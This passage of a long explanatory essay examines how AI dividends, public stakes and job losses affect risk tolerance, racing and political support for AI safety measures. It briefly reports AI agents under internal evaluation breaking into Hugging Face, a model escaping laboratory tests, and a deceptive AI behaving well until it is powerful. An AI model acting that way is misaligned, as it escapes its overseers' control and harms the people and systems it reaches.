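| Situation | Life now | Life if AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
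| No policy | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| Security until AI arrives | 5 | 6 | 17% |
| Security that also continues afterwards | 5 | 7 | 29% |
| Dividend only if AI succeeds | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Security until AI arrives, then a dividend | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| No policy, and AI leaves her poorer | 4 | 3 | None |

Better unemployment benefits and a dividend from AI can therefore have opposite effects on how much risk people accept. Many people may expect to lose from AI, like the person in the last row. In a February 2026 survey cited by Garekar, only 17% of Americans thought AI would have a positive impact on the country over the next decade. Someone who expects to lose has no reason to accept any risk, but a dividend of 2 would raise the 3 in the last row to 5 and the risk that person would accept from zero to 20%.

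### Going ahead or waiting

The table compares only AI now with no AI ever, but the clerk could also wait for a safer version. Suppose she has 40 years left, the risk is 20% today, and ten years of safety work would cut it to 10%. The next table multiplies the value of her life by the years she can expect to enjoy it.

| Policy | Go ahead now | Wait ten years | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
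| None | 192 | 202 | 10 |
| Security until AI arrives | 192 | 212 | 20 |
| Dividend only if AI succeeds | 256 | 256 | 0 |

Security doubles the advantage of waiting because it makes the ten years more comfortable. The dividend removes that advantage because she would lose ten years of payments by waiting. But cutting the risk from 20% to 10% without any delay would be worth 24 to her without the dividend and 32 with it. People who own a share of AI's future might therefore oppose a long pause but support spending much more on safety.

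How much a delay reduces risk depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgment. In one alternative, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the normal development path, but because it starts later, it has more chips and can keep using the spare ones for safety research. This reduces the risk to 8%, even if safety research is a good deal less productive than in Gan's main scenario.

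The clerk would reject a 75% risk in every row of the first table and accept an 8% risk in every row except the last. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but all of the value over the first two. A clerk who expected a dividend for decades could easily bear that loss, while a government that needed AI revenue before the next election might not.

### How much risk is growth worth?

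Economists have worked out a more careful version of the clerk's choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until:

value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ annual risk

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until the two sides are equal.

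How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. At γ = 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, as in the earlier example of the clerk and the taxpayer.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
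| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should stop immediately at any of these values of γ. Because Jones invented both risk figures, the table is more useful for showing how sharply the answer changes than for any particular number.

By the same formula, security might make people more cautious. With γ at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 years of her own consumption, so even at an annual extinction risk of 2% she would want to use AI for about five years. That would expose her to a 10% risk of extinction and raise her consumption to 86% of today's average. If a government benefit raised her consumption to that level now, she would no longer want to take the risk. Jones also expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than rich people, though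 in his model everyone gets the same growth and no one loses from AI.

For people who are already comfortable, a larger cash dividend might make little difference to the risk they accept. At γ = 2, the average American's wellbeing is 6 in the model's units and could never exceed 7, no matter how much she consumed. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, has no such limit, because it also rises as extra consumption becomes less useful. In Jones's fuller model, where extinction is a single risk taken at the start, she would accept up to a 4.9% risk for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

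Medical gains raise the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption does, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A health service that gave everyone AI-developed treatments could therefore raise people's tolerance of risk more than cash payments would. In the survey Garekar cites, 57% of Americans were optimistic about AI in medical research and only 19% about its effect on the economy.

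Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than his figures imply.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

A society that shares AI's gains might spend some of them on preventing a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat safety as a luxury. In their model, a government gives up some consumption to reduce the risk from technology:

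C = A × x

annual risk = d × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy, and C is their consumption. The constant d sets the overall level of danger. Better technology makes the world richer and more dangerous, and lowering x makes it safer.

The government spends nothing on safety while people are poor, and the risk rises. Once they are rich enough, it spends a growing share of output on safety and the risk falls. With the paper's illustrative values (α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5), each doubling of technology eventually raises consumption by 32% and cuts the annual risk by 13%, while the rest of the potential gain goes to safety. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the risk never falls fast enough.

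Faster growth can make people safer in this model, because they spend less time in the dangerous middle period. With the annual risk at about 0.1% today, the chance of long-term survival is roughly 65%, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version, concludes in its abstract that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

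Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is weak support for a faster AI takeoff. In their main model, the danger comes from having a technology, and all technology advances together, including whatever makes it safer. If the danger instead comes from inventing new things, the effect of speed is ambiguous, and an intelligence explosion would involve a lot of invention in a short time. They also assume that the government weighs safety against consumption correctly, and concede that bad policy could reverse the result.

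The model also has only one decision-maker, so it can't distinguish a country where everyone gets richer from one where only the owners of AI do. If takeoff doubled average income while clerks got poorer, most voters might not want to spend more on safety. Taxes and transfers could make more people willing to pay for it. The transfers would have to arrive before the most dangerous steps to have their full effect, but expecting them might help too. The government in the model becomes more careful as soon as it expects faster growth, because it has a better future to protect.

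Far more spending on safety could be justified even at existing incomes. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety.

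Rivalry could prevent a rich society from acting on a preference for safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, a commenter objects that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. Fear of losing to competitors might similarly lead companies to neglect safety, even if everyone who works there would prefer to be careful.

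### Rivals with a stake in each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

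A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly, by an amount ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

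s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows its results for five teams with μ at 1, along with the corresponding results for teams that know each other's capabilities.

| Enmity (e) | Disaster risk, capabilities unknown | Disaster risk, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 39% |

Armstrong and colleagues don't model company shares, but a stake in a rival would reduce enmity (e) by giving the loser part of the prize. If teams care only about money, e is 1 minus the ratio of the loser's payoff to the winner's. Without stakes, losers get nothing and e is 1.

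With five teams, giving the losers small stakes has little effect on the risk. If the winner keeps 60% of the prize and each of the four losers gets 10% (e = 0.83), the risk falls from 80% to 76%, assuming no team knows any team's capability, including its own. To remove the risk entirely, each loser would need 80% as much as the winner. The winner would then keep about 24% of the prize and each loser would get 19%, which is nearly an equal split. With only two teams, giving the loser a third of the prize would be enough. Stakes would therefore work better alongside mergers or joint projects, which Armstrong and colleagues also suggest.

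Enmity between rivals is only partly about money. A laboratory's leaders may believe that a rival would misuse powerful AI, and a government may fear what a foreign government would do with it. A share of the rival's profits wouldn't reassure either of them much. Competition authorities would probably also object to companies owning large parts of each other, because those companies could agree to raise prices.

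Newer work supports the concern about having many competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the industry's resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. It also finds that giving each company more resources always brings AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. If a public fund bought newly issued shares in laboratories, the laboratories would have more to spend on the race, so the effect on safety would be uncertain even if ownership made the public more cautious.

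### Can companies promise to share a windfall?

The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to promise to give away a set share of any extraordinarily large profits. A company might agree because the promise costs almost nothing unless the company becomes one of the richest in history. For example, it could pledge 20% of annual profits above $1 trillion. If it later made $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $400 billion. Divided equally, that is about $50 for each person in the world, or about $1,200 each if only Americans received it.

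Like the clerk's dividend, such a promise would make people willing to accept more risk. It would do little to slow a race between companies, because a losing company would still get nothing. But it might reduce hostility between countries. If the Chinese public received a share of American AI profits, and Americans a share of Chinese ones, each government would have somewhat less to fear from the other's success.

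The promise is hard to believe because a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough not to pay. It could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or spend so much on data centres that it reported no profit. Suppose the clerk thinks she has a one-in-four chance of receiving her dividend. Life after AI is then worth 6.5 to her on average, and the highest risk she would accept is 38%, not much above the original 33%. The worst case is that she believes a false promise, because she would then accept a 50% risk for a life worth 8 and get one worth 6.

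A company could make its promise to share the gains more credible by handing over shares now, before anyone knows what they will be worth. Anthropic's proposed capital accounts could hold such shares. The permit auctions in Plan A would collect money before companies build their robots and chips, so the dividend would depend less on the companies' goodwill later. People would still have to trust the government to keep paying it.

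### Should the government own part of the AI companies?

Public ownership of AI companies entered mainstream American politics in 2026. In June, Garekar reported that President Trump was preparing to host the leaders of top AI companies at the White House to discuss government stakes in their companies. Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in a newspaper article. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on each AI company's stock. Sanders argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and should benefit everyone. Senator Elizabeth Warren instead wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres, which would raise revenue without giving the government shares.

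Shares can come with votes and access to information. A government with a seat on the board might learn about a dangerous test result early enough to stop a release. It would also have reasons for caution that private investors lack, since they can lose only what they invested, while a government has to deal with all the damage to its citizens.

A fund that owned half of every American laboratory, as Sanders's might, would earn the same whichever of them won, so its enmity in the race model would be zero. The laboratories would become more careful only if the fund controlled their decisions, because managers and other shareholders would still want their own company to win. The fund might also worsen the race with China by giving the American government a larger financial interest in an American victory.

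Anton Leicht argues against government stakes in AI developers in his interview with ChinaTalk. If public revenue depends on a few developers, the government has a reason to protect their profits at the expense of the companies that use AI or supply its infrastructure. Suppose a new rule moves $100 million of profit from a developer to insurers. Corporate tax revenue stays the same because both pay the same rate. But if the public also owns 10% of the developer, that stake earns about $8 million less after tax, so the government has a reason to oppose the rule even if it is good for the economy.

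Spreading the stakes across many industries would reduce this bias, but Leicht thinks the result would be a poor copy of the stock market. Many of the start-ups that gain most from AI aren't listed, so the fund would miss them. He prefers the corporate income tax, which takes a share of profits wherever they arise. But a tax doesn't give the public shareholder votes, so it can't replace a stake meant to influence how a laboratory behaves.

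A stake also gives the government a reason to favour speed, though in theory a weak one. Suppose a six-month delay costs a developer $40 billion in profit, $4 billion of which would have gone to the public through its 10% stake. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The government should therefore accept the $4 billion loss if the delay reduces the chance of extinction by just over one in a million.

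Politicians may not decide that way, because the $4 billion appears in the budget and the reduction in risk doesn't. This bias toward revenue would probably grow if the money paid for something voters relied on, such as a monthly dividend. Those voters might demand more spending on safety, as the clerk would, but they would also notice at once if a pause reduced their payments.

A government may be able to get the influence without the revenue. A golden share gives its holder special powers, such as a veto over certain decisions, and need not pay a dividend. ChinaTalk lists golden shares among the ideas that would backfire, but Leicht's main argument is about revenue, which a veto-only share wouldn't bring in. The government could still abuse the veto to help favoured companies. If it also wanted revenue, it could put the profit-making shares in a diversified fund and leave safety decisions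 to a regulator whose budget didn't depend on those shares.

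## Would mass job loss improve or worsen the control of advanced AI?

People who fear losing control of advanced AI disagree about whether to protect workers from its economic effects. Anton Leicht argues that governments will make better decisions about superintelligence if earlier AI systems haven't thrown politics into turmoil, and this is a reason to soften job losses. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo argue that mass job losses could unite workers behind a ban on advanced AI research, and that income support might prevent this.

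Both arguments assume that compensation reduces resistance, and the best evidence for this comes from trade. They differ mainly over what angry workers would get governments to do. Mass job loss seems more likely to lead to limits on the use of AI at work than to a ban on research, so it would probably make advanced AI harder to control. This matters less if takeoff is too fast for the politics of job loss to affect it.

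### Leicht's case for calm

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (2025), Leicht assumes that human-level AI will disrupt the economy before superintelligence arrives. He expects the gap to last years because employers will be slow to adopt AI, researchers may need new breakthroughs, and data centres take time to build.

During the gap, voters will care much more about AI, and governments will consider drastic measures. They could decide what safety rules developers must follow, whether companies or governments build superintelligence, and whether anyone builds it at all. Governments have this power because advanced AI needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. They could also use this power badly, for example by hastily nationalising the laboratories and leaving a few officials with enormous power.

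Leicht thinks nobody knows enough yet to write good rules for superintelligence, so he would rather protect the conditions in which people will eventually write them. Mass layoffs threaten those conditions because human-level AI could replace office workers in many regions at once, including young people and the well-off, and politicians might respond with a crackdown on AI or with social programmes the country can't afford. Leicht therefore recommends studying the effects on jobs and bringing unions and political parties into the discussion before the issue becomes partisan.

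His argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion, as he acknowledges. If superintelligence arrived 19 months after AI took over AI research, there might be little labour disruption before the important decisions were made.

Calm politics could also mean that nobody pays attention. Leicht expects ambitious proposals to become viable only once human-level AI is widespread and voters care about it. His approach depends on voters being concerned without panicking, and generous benefits might reduce their concern as well as their panic.

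### Would jobs crowd out other AI policy?

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025), Leicht predicts that jobs could dominate the whole AI policy debate once AI affects employment. Voters notice job losses easily, because unemployment is always in the news and most people would know someone affected. Job security also strongly influences how they vote, and politicians are practised at promising jobs. At the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, executives promised enormous changes to science and productivity, but journalists repeatedly asked about employment.

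If Leicht is right, a proposal to test models for dangerous behaviour would struggle to get attention unless its supporters could explain how it would affect jobs. But concern about jobs wouldn't necessarily produce strict AI laws. In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, Leicht expects Democrats to gain more than Republicans from opposing AI, since more of their voters are young, urban office workers. Republicans have publicly supported the data-centre boom and can point to the construction jobs it creates.

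Leicht also worries that politicians will want to act before anyone has given them a workable plan. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, he expects them to fall back on old ideas such as tariffs, antitrust cases and anti-automation rules like those American dockworkers have won. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, he uses the dockworkers, who are far fewer and less wealthy than office workers, to show how much a small group can achieve. Their union stopped a plan to automate American ports even though rival countries had already automated theirs.

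Recent events suggest that other issues can still get attention. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration's current approach to AI grew out of alarm about the hacking abilities of one model, Mythos. Banks contacted the Treasury, senior officials became involved, and the administration intervened even though it had publicly opposed regulation. Unemployment was low at the time, though, so this doesn't show what would happen in a jobs crisis.

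The episode is better evidence for Leicht's broader claim that an unprepared government builds its rules around whatever shocks it first. He says the resulting system depends too heavily on giving defenders early access to a model so they can repair their software. Early access makes sense for hacking, but nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that a future model might help to design. If mass layoffs had been the first shock, officials might have written staffing rules that did nothing about hacking or pathogens.

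### Sterri and Skjelbred's case for anger

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) assume that humanity's survival may require a long-lasting international ban on advanced AI research. They use "ban" to include a temporary moratorium that gives safety researchers more time.

Their paper responds to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that suitable accidents will happen. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late. A deceptive AI system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to be dangerous.

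They consider job losses more reliable. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be unemployed for a long time while they look for work or retrain. Some may not bother to retrain if they expect AI to take the next job too. Their anger could bring together unions, groups campaigning for economic justice and even small businesses that AI threatens to bankrupt. On this view, labour movements could press governments around the world for a ban more effectively than a small group of AI safety experts.

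The argument depends on people losing their jobs quickly. If they lose them gradually, new kinds of work have time to appear, governments can quiet the opposition with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, oppose labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and income support such as UBI. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write.

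But they also say that a rational expectation of widespread automation might be enough to mobilise people. If so, workers could organise before most of them lost anything, and nobody would need to withhold benefits from them. Union leaders were already campaigning against the AI race in April 2026, when there was no mass unemployment.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply in *AI Survival Stories* that labour unrest has usually delayed automation without permanently stopping it. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the textile industry. The one lasting success they mention is a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. That law restricts the use of a machine in one state, which is far easier than stopping research everywhere.

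Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that unrest in one country would change policy in another. If European workers won a ban, the United States and China could continue, and their faster growth would tempt Europe to rejoin them. American workers have little influence over the Chinese government. A shared fear of unemployment might produce similar movements in many countries, as Sterri and Skjelbred hope, but each movement would still have to win in its own country.

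Rapid automation could also make AI harder to give up. An insurer that has closed its claims department can't easily stop using the software that replaced it. This dependence would be a bigger obstacle to removing AI from workplaces than to banning AI research, since a research ban could leave existing systems running. But companies that depend on AI might still help its developers fight a ban because they want better versions.

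### What would the anger cost?

Sterri and Skjelbred concede that mass unemployment could increase several dangers. A larger number of skilled people might become desperate or angry enough to use AI for an attack. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on an international ban. Instability could also raise tension between countries and make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

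They admit that their strategy is "at the very least, ethically dubious", but argue that it is better than letting AI accidents happen. Society usually lets firms replace workers with machines if the firms follow basic rules such as giving notice, partly because automation is supposed to benefit almost everyone in the long run.

This defence has two weaknesses. The ban might prevent many of the long-run benefits that normally justify automation, so workers would suffer the losses without getting those benefits. The strategy would then have to be justified by the chance of preventing a catastrophe, and Sterri and Skjelbred criticise accident leveraging for relying on benefits that are just as uncertain.

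The other weakness is that withholding help is different from allowing automation. An insurer may be entitled to dismiss a clerk, but that doesn't entitle someone else to campaign against her unemployment benefits to make her angrier. Cappelen and colleagues say they propose responding to accidents after they happen, without causing or allowing them. A similar version of the labour strategy would try to reduce workers' losses and use whatever anger remained to argue for a ban.

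### Would voters restrict research or only deployment?

Leicht told ChinaTalk that 10% unemployment would lead to a pause on deployment, but not necessarily on development. He expects voters to be upset mainly because AI is suddenly everywhere, so politicians would stop companies from rolling it out. AI labs could still use their best models internally to build better ones.

The laws and demands so far mostly fit this prediction. Illinois protects teachers and therapists from replacement by AI, and the president of the Teamsters union wants a human safety driver in every robotaxi, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Such rules could satisfy a therapist or driver even if AI research accelerated.

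Like a token tax, a deployment ban might speed up research at first, because laboratories could move chips from customers to research. The shift could be much larger under a ban. If customer use fell by half at the laboratory in the earlier example, which has 60 chips serving customers and 40 doing research, moving the 30 spare chips to research would raise its research capacity by 75%.

Sterri and Skjelbred share the concern about deployment bans. They argue that investors could keep funding research while waiting for a ban to end, and that companies would then release much more capable systems all at once. Suppose AI could do 10% of office tasks when a three-year ban began and 50% when it ended. The ban would have postponed the employment crisis and made it worse, because employers could try to automate half of all office work almost immediately, using systems that few people outside the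 laboratories had tested.

A deployment ban meant to protect jobs would have some safety benefits while it lasted, since fewer people could misuse the newest models. But it would do little about a model that escapes during a laboratory's own tests. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under internal evaluation at OpenAI, so such a ban wouldn't have stopped them.

Restrictions on data centres are the main exception to the pattern, because the same chips can serve customers or do research. Leicht thinks a broad group of people who dislike AI for different reasons could support a moratorium on construction. A moratorium might be the most likely way for anger about jobs to slow research, though it would leave existing chips running. Leicht also worries that it could push development abroad or out of sight.

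An indefinite halt to AI development would be much harder to pass. Leicht expects it would crash the stock market and doubts that any government would accept that. A severe recession could also keep displaced workers from finding other jobs, which would make them less likely to support the halt.

### Would dangerous AI arrive first?

Job losses can lead to a ban in time only if they come before AI becomes too dangerous to control. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this order because building advanced AI is expensive. Investors want to see a profitable product before they pay for the next model, so employers will probably start replacing workers before any model threatens humanity.

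This reply is hard to reconcile with their warning about deployment bans. If investors need steady sales, a ban would cut off much of the money for research. If they are patient enough to fund research through a ban, they might also fund it before AI has replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred could answer that investors become more patient once AI has proved its value, but then a few profitable products, such as coding tools, might be enough to keep a laboratory funded.

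So far, accidents involving AI have come before mass job loss. By the summer of 2026, break-ins by AI agents had led laboratories to pause some of their own research, while unemployment remained low. The pauses fell well short of a ban, but they suggest that accidents may persuade people to slow down at least as effectively as job losses would.

### When would a ban be worth the unrest?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2% with a lasting research ban and 20% without one, and that a country with generous benefits has a 5% chance of achieving a ban. Mass job loss might raise that chance, but it might also raise the risk without a ban, because an overwhelmed government writes worse rules. Whether job loss would lower the overall risk depends on which effect is larger.

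| Situation | Chance of a research ban | Risk without a ban | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous benefits and calm politics | 5% | 20% | 19.1% |
| Unrest, with no harm to other policy | 20% | 20% | 16.4% |
| Unrest that also leads to worse policy | 20% | 24% | 19.6% |
| Unrest that restricts only deployment | 5% | 24% | 22.9% |

In this example, unrest quadruples the chance of a research ban, but it reduces the total risk only if it adds less than about 3.4 percentage points to the risk when there is no ban. The last row is the worst because the country has unrest but no ban. The table leaves out the extra danger of war, which would make unrest look worse in every row.

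Nobody has measured these quantities. Cappelen and colleagues say they don't know how to weigh stronger support for a ban against the difficulty of removing AI once it is widespread, and that the challenge is to find a way to test or model the idea. The lack of evidence matters more for Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy, because it would certainly harm workers for a benefit that may never come. Softening job losses helps workers even if Leicht is wrong about its effect on AI policy.

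### Could the strategy survive publicity?

Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that people who did nothing to prevent job losses would struggle to lead a workers' campaign against AI. They propose dividing the AI safety community, so that some members speed up automation while others build alliances with workers. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out.

The plan is already public because it appeared in an academic journal. If safety campaigners followed it, an AI company could quote the paper to any union thinking of joining them. A union leader whose members had lost their benefits would have good reason to refuse.

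Even a less cynical campaign could lose its influence if it looked manufactured. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht discusses a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down. He thinks the opposition succeeded because politicians believed it came from ordinary voters, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the opposition if safety groups had organised it. He adds that senior officials already watch where AI safety groups get their money. That would make a secret division of labour hard to hide from them.

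An honest campaign could support both good benefits and limits on research. It would lose whatever extra anger hardship might create, but workers would have more reason to trust it. It would also fit Sterri and Skjelbred's point that people can mobilise because they expect automation.

### Making jobs part of AI safety

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that protecting workers is part of AI safety. It accepts that catastrophic misuse and loss of control are pressing problems, but contends that the field has neglected AI's effect on people's livelihoods. It cites a study which found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT was introduced. Its recommendations include support for displaced workers, payment for people whose work companies use to train AI, and a broader range of voices in AI policy.

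Their most relevant argument for control is that replacing human labour could weaken people's influence over society. A government or company that needs workers has to take some account of what they want. On this view, Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy would let workers lose some of the power they need to win a ban, because a strike by clerks, for example, isn't much of a threat once software does their work.

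The paper doesn't show that better labour policy would prevent a dangerous AI system from escaping control. Paying writers for training data, for instance, might be fair without making a model safer. A safety group that adopted the paper's whole agenda could spend much of its time on problems that have little to do with catastrophe.

*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns against taking positions on issues that safety doesn't require. The author thinks this habit helped make climate change a partisan issue. The essay accepts political fights over issues such as chips and treaties, but objects to unrelated ones such as housing. By that test, unemployment insurance belongs on the safety agenda only if it affects how governments handle advanced AI, as Leicht thinks it does.

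### Have unions and safety advocates joined forces?

They have begun to meet and share allies but have not yet formed a lasting coalition. In an early attempt, Leicht says, safety advocates sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting against data centres and researchers who study extreme risks.

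Senator Bernie Sanders has since become the most prominent link between them. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In April he appeared with the presidents of the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous".

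What they agreed to demand is less clear. Futurism's *Injury to One* describes a renewed call to pause AI development until there are adequate safety nets for displaced workers. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* describes Sanders as pushing for a moratorium on building data centres. A pause that ends once workers have a safety net would suit a union, but a safety advocate would want it to last until researchers could control the AI.

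Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First defends a broad coalition anyway. He told Transformer that Congress will act on AI in some form, and that the organised groups that show up will shape the law. He thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres will draw far more people than talk of extinction. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll.

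Leicht objects that the more popular causes would take over. A movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, whereas good safety policy changes as the technology does. Members could also mistake a harmful result for a victory, for example if a laboratory stopped selling its best model but kept using it internally. He prefers small groups that each represent particular people, such as workers or artists, and campaign on a specific issue. Such a group could bargain for a rule that served both its own cause and safety without agreeing with safety advocates about everything.

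No law appears to have come from a joint campaign by unions and safety advocates. The defeat of the federal moratorium preserved state AI laws but didn't create any new ones, and Leicht credits that defeat mostly to populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. The state laws that protect particular occupations restrict AI deployment.

Sanders's data-centre bill comes closest to combining the two agendas, because Congress would have to address both job losses and the safety of AI products before construction could resume. But a rule requiring approval before a product's release might not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Unions could get most of what they want from the bill without closing this gap, so safety advocates would have to persuade them to help.

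## Could temporary arrangements settle who holds power afterwards?

If AI takes over most human work, people may never again have as much bargaining power as they have now. The benefits and ownership rules that people win before then could last much longer than anyone intended, or governments could cancel them once recipients can no longer object effectively.

The argument for both possibilities is that citizens have influence partly because governments and companies need their work and taxes. AI reduces that need, so the rules people secure beforehand may be the last they can bargain for. The evidence that being needed gives people influence is fairly good, but it is much less certain that AI will make most people unnecessary. Even if it does, votes and courts might protect them for a long time.

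### Why governments and companies need people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People generate taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government funded by workers' taxes gains from good schools and reliable courts. Technology companies offer engineers high salaries and perks such as free laundry because a competitor might otherwise hire them.

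Governments still depend heavily on workers. According to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment raised just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.)

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that people influence society without trying to, as well as deliberately through votes, strikes and boycotts. An economy that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive, trained and reasonably healthy, whatever its leaders want. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. American workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century.

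To illustrate how much leverage workers could lose if labour's share of income fell to 20%, suppose output is Y = K^(1−a) × L^a, where K is capital, L is labour and a is labour's share.

| Workers on strike | Output lost when labour's share is 60% | Output lost when labour's share is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 34% | 13% |
| 90% | 75% | 37% |

Labour's share is only a rough guide to the damage a strike can do, because it measures what employers pay for work and not what they would lose without it. In the last row, a strike cuts output by 37% even though workers earn 20% of income, since the last few workers are the hardest to do without. A few hundred engineers who run the electricity grid earn a tiny fraction of national income, but they could cut off power to every data centre. In other industries, employers might rent AI systems to cover for the strikers and lose almost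 nothing.

The source of tax revenue would shift as well. Suppose national income is 100, and the government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%. If labour's share of income is 60%, workers pay 15 of the 21 that the government collects. If labour's share falls to 20%, they pay 5 of 17. Raising the tax rate on capital income to 20% would bring revenue back to 21, but owners of capital would then pay 16 of it, and the government would have more reason to listen to them.

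### What happened in oil states

Drago and Laine call this danger the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse". Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A government funded by oil revenue gains little from educating its citizens, because it needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil out.

But oil states have treated their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, kept the same autocratic rulers for decades and later earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

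Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face credible threats of revolt. This suggests that people can get help from a government that doesn't need their work if it fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that such help would survive advanced AI, because AI surveillance and autonomous drones might leave a government with little to fear from its people.

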